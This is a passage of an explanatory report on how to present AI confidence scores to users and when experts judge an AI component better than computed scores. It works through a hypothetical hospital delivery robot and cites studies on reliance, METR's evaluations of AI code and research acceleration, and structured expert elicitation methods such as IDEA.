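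These ratings don't show that labels are better than percentages, because a format that increases trust may also increase trust in wrong answers. The researchers also varied the confidence shown independently of correctness, so following it couldn't have helped participants judge the answers. The experiment shows how people react to an indicator, but not how much a reliable one would help them.

Percentages seem to work better for comparing whole systems. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to rate two programs that recognise handwritten digits. The first scored 99% on one test but only 80% on another, which was meant to show whether it could handle new images. The second scored 95% and 90%. After reading an explanation of the two tests, participants gave the second program better ratings for trustworthiness and related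 qualities (d = 0.70). About half of them also saw a visual map of the images on which each program was uncertain. They were no more satisfied with the map than the rest were with plain percentages, and some people found its background colours confusing. The study suggests that percentages could help a manager choose between two robots, but it is weaker evidence about nurses, because participants never had to accept or reject individual outputs.

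### Putting warnings on the right cases

Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it from a set that the person can't see. They showed recordings of this task to 210 people in Britain, who judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

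| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with doubts added only to wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with doubts added where the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

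A useful measure of appropriate reliance is the rate at which people accept right moves minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. It is zero if they accept both equally often, and it doesn't improve if they just become more suspicious of everything.

The large gain from doubts on wrong moves depended on the researchers knowing which moves were wrong. They added doubts to about half of those moves and to none of the right ones. A real system has to use its own uncertainty, which barely helped identify wrong moves in this experiment. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Participants who saw these warnings were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than those who saw only the description, although this difference could be due to chance. They were also less willing to accept right moves that carried a warning.

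The precise description helped even though it included no measure of confidence, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. The robot could similarly display "insulin to Ward 7, then blood samples to the laboratory" before it leaves. A nurse who wanted the insulin sent to Ward 1 could then notice the mistake at once.

### Why the best display depends on the task

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several displays in two kinds of task and paid participants for each correct answer. One hundred students solved visual puzzles that involved finding the missing picture in a pattern, and 80 solved verbal logic problems from law-school admission tests. The students were split into groups of 20. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them.

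| Task and display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Verbal: expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal: AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

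Students were most accurate with probabilities in the visual task and least accurate with them in the verbal task, though the differences between the AI displays in the visual task were not significant. The quality of the probabilities may explain part of this contrast. In the visual task, the AI often spread its probabilities over several answers, which gave students a reason to look again. In the verbal task, it often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. Students could also compare a written explanation with the text of a logic problem more easily than with a pattern of shapes. The two tasks used different AI models as well, so the study can't separate these causes.

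A student who accepted every AI answer would have scored 60%. Only the group with AI-written explanations in the verbal task clearly beat that. In the visual task, accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The researchers applied this rule after the experiment, so the gain may not carry over to new puzzles. Still, it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that students didn't fully use.

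Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players in live tournaments. Each team answered first, then saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. Players rarely based a decision on the scores, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. They may have used the scores mainly when they had nothing else to go on, so the comparison doesn't show that the scores caused the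 errors. In one case, an AI that wrongly answered carbon was 93% confident, while the other, which correctly answered nitrogen, was 87% confident. A hospital that displays confidence scores from several components should make sure that 90% means the same thing for each of them.

These studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. People can give a better system a higher rating, as in Newen and colleagues' study, and still be unable to tell which of its outputs are wrong. A number can also influence decisions without improving them, either because it contains little information about errors or because the user has no better alternative.

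### Can a score replace experience?

With experience, the trivia teams raised their success rate at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed from 27% to 75%. Gaining such experience with dangerous equipment is expensive and can lead to injuries. In *Technology Trust*, Anderson and Mun (2021) proposed testing whether a trust score could replace it when military users decide whether to adopt an autonomous system.

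Anderson and Mun began with informal interviews with a small group of serving soldiers and veterans. These users considered hands-on experience critical, gave as much weight to their team's opinion of a device as to their own experience, and tended to reject new equipment in favour of older systems they trusted. Anderson and Mun's score gives a system up to 100 points each for its hardware, algorithms and links, for a maximum of 300. They borrowed this format from the Marine Corps fitness test because military users already know it.

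The plan was to show the score to one group and withhold it from another. Both groups would assess systems with three levels of human control: autonomous, remote-controlled and tethered. Participants would rate how useful and easy to use each system seemed and say whether they intended to use it. After field trials, they would answer the same questions again.

In a dissertation also titled *Technology Trust*, Anderson (2021) reported an experiment that varied the level of automation and the information given about three systems. In high-risk scenarios, people developed trust in a system only if they received information about how it worked. The level of automation made no difference.

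This is a good reason to inform users before they adopt a system, but it doesn't show that a score can replace experience. Anderson measured trust by perceived usefulness, ease of use and intention to use, and a false score could raise all three. Anderson and Mun recognised that inaccurate information in a score could have significant effects, but they did not study them. A stronger test would compare the choices of people who saw only the score with those of people who had used the systems, and check which choices turned out well.

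### Choosing a form of display

The hospital can present the same evidence in several ways:

| Form | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" | Easy to compare with a threshold | Users disagree about its meaning |
| Frequency | "90 of the last 100 plans like this were right" | Makes clear what the number refers to | Someone must define "like this" |
| Range | "56% to 94%" | Reveals how little evidence there is | Doesn't tell a nurse whether to check |
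| Grade | "Check this plan" | Needs no arithmetic | Hides the costs behind the threshold |
| Component profile | Detector 99%, planner 80% | Reveals the weak component | Too much detail for a quick decision |

Warren and colleagues compared percentages with labels, but none of these experiments tested frequencies or ranges, so the case for those two forms rests on reasoning. A frequency removes the ambiguity that came up in the interviews, because "90 of the last 100 plans" can't mean that 90% of this plan is right. A range is more useful to a manager than to a nurse. A manager who sees the original planner's range, 56% to 94%, may decide to collect more evidence before buying the robot. The nurse has to decide about one plan now, and it isn't clear how she should act on a range.

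A grade suits the nurse best if it names an action. "Medium confidence" still leaves the nurse to work out what to do, whereas "Check this plan" already takes the threshold into account. The hospital can set a stricter threshold for dangerous drugs without asking nurses to remember it. It must then review the thresholds when costs change. (Grades that help decide whether to release a system raise different questions.)

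A component profile is better suited to the manager, who can ask the supplier to improve the planner or restrict what it does. Adding up the parts, as in Anderson and Mun's total out of 300, would lose this advantage, because a total can hide a failing component, as a mean can.

For the robot, a sensible starting point is to show nurses the planned stops in plain words, with a "check" label where needed, and to show the manager a profile with the number of trials behind each figure.

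### A small user test before release

Suppose the hospital is considering a newer planner whose scores fall on both sides of the 95% threshold. The hospital could recruit 40 nurses and other staff who will use the robot. Each person would judge two sets of 20 logged plans, one with scores and one without. Half the participants would start with the scored set, and the hospital would vary which set has scores from person to person.

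Both sets should contain the same mixture of right and wrong plans, and the scores should match the results as closely as possible. For example, ten plans could have a score of 99% and all be right, while another ten have a score of 60% and six of them are right. Participants would decide whether to accept or check each plan, knowing that a check costs 1 minute and a wrong delivery 20. The fixed rules and the threshold would give these results for each set:

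| Strategy | Minutes lost |
|---|---|
| Accept every plan | 80 |
| Check every plan | 20 |
| Check only plans with a score below 95% | 10 |

Before judging the plans with scores, participants should explain in their own words what "60%" means and estimate how many of 100 plans with that score would be wrong. After each set, they should judge one extra plan that contains a mistake any experienced nurse would notice. In the set with scores, the extra plan should have a score of 99%. The extra plans don't count towards the minutes lost, but they show whether a high score stops people from reading the plan.

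Participants shouldn't have to correct the plans during the test. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust…* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports experiments in which people who corrected the boxes a program had drawn around objects trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers as right or wrong. The effect didn't appear in a task where the right answer was partly a matter of opinion. Most plans are clearly right or wrong, so asking for corrections could lower participants' opinion of the planner for reasons unrelated to the display.

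Suppose that without the score, participants accept on average 12 of the 16 right plans and 3 of the 4 wrong ones. Both rates are 75%, so the difference is zero, and they lose 65 minutes. With the score, they still accept 12 right plans but only 1 wrong one. The difference rises to 50 percentage points and the loss falls to 27 minutes. Participants now rely on the system much more appropriately, but the hospital would lose only 20 minutes if it removed the score and told everyone to check every plan.

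The hospital should not show the number if any of these things happen:

- More than one participant in ten can't explain what the number refers to. (The exact limit is a choice, but the hospital should set it before the test.)
- The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong plans doesn't increase.
- Participants lose at least as many minutes as they would under the best fixed rule.
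- More participants miss the obvious mistake when the plan has a high score.

A test of this size can detect only large effects. Poelitz and colleagues had about 42 people in each group, and a 21-point difference in how often people accepted wrong moves was only just significant. Comparing each participant's results with and without the score makes the hospital's test more sensitive, but a small improvement could still be due to chance. If participants fail only the question about meaning, the hospital can replace the percentage with a frequency and repeat the test with different staff.

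## Finding the components that experts assess better than a computer

Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. The hospital should therefore be wary if a pharmacist who has supplied its wards for 20 years offers to judge the planner without a score.

### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient will recover or a released prisoner will reoffend. In clinical prediction, a professional forms an opinion from the information. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule such as an equation turns the information into a forecast. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and the professionals did better in almost none of them.

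Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and concluded that mechanical prediction is almost always as good as clinical prediction or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that it was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, roughly half, the two methods were about equally accurate. Even then, the formula is preferable because it costs less and always gives the same answer to the same case.

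These studies compared ways of combining information that somebody had already collected. Grove and Meehl's examples of this information include interviewers' ratings, so a formula can outperform expert judgement while relying on what experts noticed. The studies therefore give the hospital a reason not to let the pharmacist combine the evidence by intuition, but they don't show that it can do without the pharmacist's observations.

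### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception when someone knows a relevant fact that is too rare for the formula to include. Suppose a formula predicts, from years of records, that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction.

The difficulty is to recognise a broken leg when one sees it. Suppose a formula is right in a proportion a of cases. An expert who overrules it gains a correct answer if the formula was wrong (and the expert's replacement is right), but loses one if the formula was right. If both kinds of error cost the same, overruling pays only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right. The fact that prompts the expert to overrule must then satisfy

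P(fact | formula wrong) / P(fact | formula right) > a / (1 − a)

For a formula that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the fact must be more than nine times as common among the formula's errors as among its successes. A broken leg easily meets this standard. An impression that the patient "seems unusually motivated" probably doesn't, and a clinician who overrules the formula on such impressions will do worse than one who never overrules it. Asking for a check has a smaller downside than replacing the answer, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

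### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. In their joint article, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had the opportunity to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Neonatal intensive care nurses who recognise infections before blood tests detect them meet both conditions. People who pick individual stocks don't, because prices are practically unpredictable from the available cues. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since it can grow without skill. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges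 only under specifiable conditions.

The same person can meet the conditions for one task but not another. The pharmacist has probably learned to spot a dangerous dose, because colleagues and patients' reactions soon reveal a mistake. But the pharmacist may never have practised estimating how often a language model will misread a request.

An expert who meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions is reliable, but not necessarily better than a formula. If the cues are regular and someone records them along with the outcomes, a formula can use them too. Formulas do well where cues are weak, because they apply them consistently. They also do well where nearly everything is predictable, because people's attention lapses. To do better than a formula, the expert usually has to know something that isn't in the data.

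### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good modern test of this idea, because a program can check code automatically and an expert can read it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two methods twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the original developers' tests. METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the study gives little evidence about code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix such an attempt, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original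 developers to do the tasks.

METR's staff would not have had to maintain the code themselves. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the automated tests.

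Part of this gap came from the maintainers. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, which raised 34% to 50% and shrank the gap to 24 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes over style and the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking different code or failing to solve the problem, which shows that they were finding real defects the tests missed. But their verdicts were noisy. On average, they judged the human-written changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptance, so the last few details probably accounted for much of the disagreement.

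METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human developers, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model dated from late 2025, and the maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. Projects could also automate some of what maintainers know, for example by writing down their formatting rules and having a program check them.

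Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits, because developers write them to confirm one particular change. But among the 27 tasks METR checked, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

### Professional work

There is often no equivalent of a software test for a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide presentation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to judge such work instead. The 220 tasks covered 44 occupations and were drawn from a larger set written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. Other specialists compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and took more than an hour per comparison on average. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as equal to or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. The blinding was imperfect because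 some models have a recognisable style.

The specialists often disagreed with one another, which makes their verdicts a less than perfect standard for automated graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later checked three newer AI judges on tasks from the same set:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Human specialists with one another | 71% |
| OpenAI's automated grader with human specialists | 66% |
| Three AI judges, in pairs | 72.3% to 77.2% |
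| One of those judges with human specialists | 71.9% (23 of 32) |

A simple model helps to interpret the 71%. Suppose one piece of work in each pair is really better, and each specialist independently picks it with probability q. Two specialists agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q = 0.82

If the automated grader picks the better work with probability g, its agreement with a specialist is

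qg + (1 − q)(1 − g) = 0.66, which gives g = 0.75

So a five-point difference in agreement would mean a difference of about eight points in accuracy. The model ignores ties and assumes that one piece of work is always better, which some specialists would dispute. It also assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the specialists'. If both are impressed by smart formatting, they will agree more often without being right more often.

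The AI judges' agreement with one another is weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason. The figure of 23 out of 32 is more relevant, but it is compatible with true agreement from about 53% to 86%. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider their own grader a full substitute for specialists, though it is much faster and cheaper. Where specialists agree only 71% of the time, a single specialist's opinion isn't a high standard.

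### Research tasks without an answer key

METR's time horizon, a widely quoted computed measure of AI ability, is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

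Even the time horizon has depended on judgement. Calculating it requires knowing how long each task takes a person, but in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured with people, and the rest had estimated times.

Kinniment and colleagues also set tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers found none of the designs useful, but they judged newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects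 trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR's researchers are well placed to judge test designs because they know which tests they need and have seen others fail. But they get slow feedback on these judgements, since it may take months of use to find out whether a promising design was any good.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring selects clear-cut tasks and so exaggerates what AI can do in messy real work. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success on benchmarks and in data OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because the extrapolation relies on a general index of AI ability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than ease of scoring. Still,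 the extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Decisions after the tests run out

A test that is too easy for a model cannot measure how capable the model is. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still had to judge whether the model could automate AI research, which was the question that mattered for safety. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement on earlier trends, a little information from Anthropic and mistakes its staff had observed, such as the model choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

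METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from the model's developer, Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own and wrote a summary for the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

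Staff who work with a model every day see failures that no benchmark contains, so it makes sense to interview them. But a single interview can't show whether colleagues disagree, and the interviewee's employer has an interest in the answers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

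An interval from 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of 2, so it can't show whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed. Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The number alone cannot resolve this disagreement, because someone has to choose the earlier period for comparison and decide how much of the increase to attribute to AI.

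Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR states that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the removals irresponsible. Even if the evidence were published, the people who make these estimates couldn't learn from their mistakes as a neonatal nurse can, because nobody will ever observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

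### When the experts' answers are wrong

Expert knowledge can also fail in the answer key, where people trust it most. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The specialists supplied the answers, and the researchers turned them into hard-to-guess numbers so a program could compare them with an AI's results.

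GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have gotten several problems wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve.

This result fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than it first appears to, because physicists have plenty of practice at calculation but get no feedback on an unpublished calculation they do alone until somebody else repeats it. Astra provided that feedback. When the expert and the model disagree, both answers should therefore be checked, regardless of which has the better reputation. This procedure misses mistakes that the expert and the model share, since those don't lead to a disagreement.

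A bad argument may also produce a correct final number. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement doesn't establish that a derivation is valid. Someone must also examine the assumptions, look for missing steps and check whether the calculations support a general conclusion.

Chandra and colleagues still see a role for physicists in choosing what to calculate. In their experience, agents asked for new problems concentrate on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier problem that is equally worthwhile. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ. Physicists' choice of problems is harder to test than their arithmetic, because it may take years to find out whether a problem was worth the effort.

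### Four questions about a component

The hospital can use this evidence to write a test of four questions for any component. Three are about weaknesses in the computed score, and the fourth is about whether an expert is likely to do better.

Experts may assess a component better than a computer when its quality depends on context that no log records. Maintainers, for example, knew their projects' conventions, which the tests didn't cover. The hospital should ask the expert to name the missing fact. If a pharmacist says that Ward 7 closes at weekends, someone can add closures to the log, and the computer will no longer be at a disadvantage. If nobody can name a missing fact, the expert may be relying on an impression that would fail the broken-leg test.

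When there are few past cases, an expert may assess a component better than a computer, because formulas and success rates both depend on a record of past cases. The expert can draw on experience of similar work elsewhere, as the pharmacist draws on thousands of prescriptions. An expert without such experience has only the same few cases as the computer and uses them less consistently.

A record can't contain a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet, but an expert who understands the mechanism can describe how it might happen and suggest a way to prevent it. Estimating how often it will happen is a different task, and the expert has had no practice at it and no feedback.

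Do the experts find out soon, clearly and many times whether their assessments were right? If they don't, a "yes" to the other three questions shows only that the computed score is weak, and the experts' opinion may be just as weak. The hospital would then do better to collect evidence or limit what the component may do.

### The detector, the brakes and the planner

| Question | Obstacle detector | Brakes | Request planner |
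|---|---|---|---|
| Does quality depend on unrecorded context? | Seldom | Seldom | Often |
| Are there few cases? | No, 1,000 encounters | No, 3,000 stops | Yes, 20 judged requests |
| Is the harm new? | Only with unfamiliar obstacles | No | Partly, since a misread sentence can send a drug astray |
| Do experts get feedback? | Yes, but they see few misses | Yes, when they inspect parts | Ward staff do; someone who only reads logs doesn't |
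| Who assesses it better? | Computer | Computer | Expert |

A nurse who watches the robot for an afternoon might see it meet 50 obstacles. If the detector catches 99% of obstacles, the nurse has a 61% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no misses. If it misses 2%, the nurse would still see no misses 36% of the time. The nurse's impression is therefore almost useless for estimating the miss rate, and the count of 990 out of 1,000 is a far better guide.

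Experts can still supply a "broken leg", a specific fact that the component's record doesn't reflect. If the purchasing manager has ordered trolleys with mirrored sides, that fact matters more than the detector's record, which includes no such trolleys. If a technician finds a crack in a brake part, that matters more than the brakes' record, because all 3,000 clean stops may have happened before the crack appeared. In both cases the hospital should act on the specific fact and not on the expert's general feeling about the component.

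For the planner, an expert has more to offer. Suppose the pharmacist reads all 20 judged requests and notices that five of them contain an abbreviated drug name. The planner got four of those five wrong and the other 15 right. (The abbreviations are invented, like the rest of the robot's record.) If abbreviations had nothing to do with the errors, the chance that all four would fall among those five requests is

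5 / 4,845 = 0.001

Here 4,845 is the number of ways to choose four requests from all 20, and 5 is the number of ways to choose four from the five with abbreviations. However, the pharmacist found the pattern after seeing the errors, and would have noticed other patterns too if they had occurred. If there were 50 equally striking patterns to find, the chance of finding at least one by luck could be as high as 5%. The hospital should therefore test the idea on new requests, half of them with abbreviations.

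Once the pharmacist has found such a cause, a simple program can recognise abbreviations and count the errors more consistently than the pharmacist can. The computer can then assess that weakness instead.

Someone must still judge whether each plan was right, and the people who see the consequences can do this best. A nurse on the receiving ward finds out within the hour that the insulin hasn't come. A reviewer who reads the same plan in a log may approve it and never hear about the missing insulin unless the hospital tells them.

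The computer can use the later planner's 1,000 judged requests to find the gap between day and night, which a reviewer who sees mostly day requests might never notice. The pharmacist and the night nurses are more useful for working out why the gap exists, for example by asking what the day staff know but leave out of their handover notes.

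## Obtaining expert judgements and checking them

Suppose the hospital wants to send the robot to the children's ward, where the planner has no record. (This case and its figures are invented too.) The ward's nurses could help predict how the planner will do there. But if a manager just asks them whether it will "be all right", nobody can check the answer later. Elicitation replaces such casual questions with a set procedure. The hospital writes a claim that could turn out true or false, chooses people with relevant knowledge and trains them on questions with known answers. It collects their estimates separately, lets them discuss their reasons and collects estimates again. It then combines the estimates and records any dissent.

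### Writing the claim

An expert's claim is easier to check if it specifies what to count, who decides and when the count ends, as in "Nurses will accept at least 180 of the planner's first 200 plans for the children's ward without correcting them." "The planner is suitable for the children's ward" is a poor claim because two people could look at the same results and still disagree about it.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends having two independent specialists review the questions. Even reviewed questions can be misunderstood. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people were asked to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous. Misreadings can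 also produce very large errors. One participant estimated that divers would see 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, when the true figure was 0.14.

### Choosing and training the experts

Seniority doesn't reliably predict who will estimate well. In Hemming and colleagues' study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Peers named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women were better at judging their own uncertainty. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The median man's ranges contained it 61% of the time and the median woman's 81%, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Most participants worked in ecology, so the study doesn't show that people without relevant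 knowledge would do as well. But it suggests that the hospital should invite a children's nurse, a pharmacist, a porter and an engineer rather than four senior pharmacists.

A small group is enough. In a study by Hemming and colleagues, groups of five to nine people were more accurate than the typical individual, and pooling all 58 people who finished the study gave no further improvement. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, so the researchers recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people.

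Training gives experts practice at expressing their uncertainty as a number, followed by feedback. Suppose two engineers each judge ten claims about the robot, of which seven are true. One says 0.9 every time and the other 0.7. Their Brier scores, the average squared gaps between probability and outcome, are:

always 0.9: (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

always 0.7: (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

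The second engineer's score is better because 0.7 matches the proportion of true claims. But neither engineer has shown any ability to tell true claims from false ones. The second may know only that about seven in ten claims of this kind are true, and the first scores no better than someone who says 0.5 every time. A third engineer might say 0.9 for six true claims and one false one, and 0.3 for the remaining true claim and two false ones. That engineer would score 0.154, despite two bad mistakes, by giving most of the true claims a higher probability than most of the false ones.

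Ten claims are also too few to show that the first engineer is overconfident. An engineer whose "0.9" claims come true 90% of the time would still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of such tests. The hospital should therefore use the ten claims for practice and collect many more before it ranks the engineers.

### Two rounds of estimates

For a yes-or-no claim, each expert gives a probability. For a quantity, Jiang and colleagues recommend asking for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the extremes. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from fixing on one number and adding a token margin.

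Experts choose different levels of confidence for their ranges, so an analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. Suppose a nurse expects 25 of the 200 plans to need correction and is 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 55. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60. The range becomes 5 to 65, and the nurse can change it if it looks wrong.

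The experts then see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss why they differ. For example, the children's nurse might explain that rooms on the ward have animal names, and that staff will ask for a delivery to "Fox". If none of the others knew this, they can lower their estimates in the second round, and the hospital can add the names to the robot's map.

Hemming and colleagues found that the second round usually helped. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth for 77% of the questions, up from 69%. The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so a second look alone may account for some of the improvement.

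### How the main protocols differ

Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare five protocols used in healthcare, including these four:

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Summaries of earlier answers, but no discussion | Agreement after several rounds, or an average |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average, sometimes weighted |
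| Cooke's classical model | None needed | Average weighted by performance on test questions |
| SHELF | Discussion led by a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |

Delphi is the easiest method to run by email, but it has no established definition of agreement. Studies that asked for single values have set the threshold for agreement anywhere from 51% to 80% of respondents. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

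IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and they don't have to agree at the end. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, the facilitator asks the group to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the result look more certain than the experts are. They found little or no evidence on which protocol gives better answers, so the choice depends mainly on the circumstances. IDEA suits the children's ward because the important facts are scattered among people with different jobs.

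Averaging can hide the most useful answer. If five people give the claim about the 200 plans a probability of 0.9 and the children's nurse gives it 0.2, the average is 0.78, which none of them believes. The record should include the nurse's estimate and the reason for it, so that if the nurse turns out to be right, the hospital will know whom to ask next time.

Averaging ranges is riskier than averaging probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions still treats both experts' ranges as likely. Jiang and colleagues describe the evidence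 as mixed and still regard averaging the endpoints as reasonable because it is simple.

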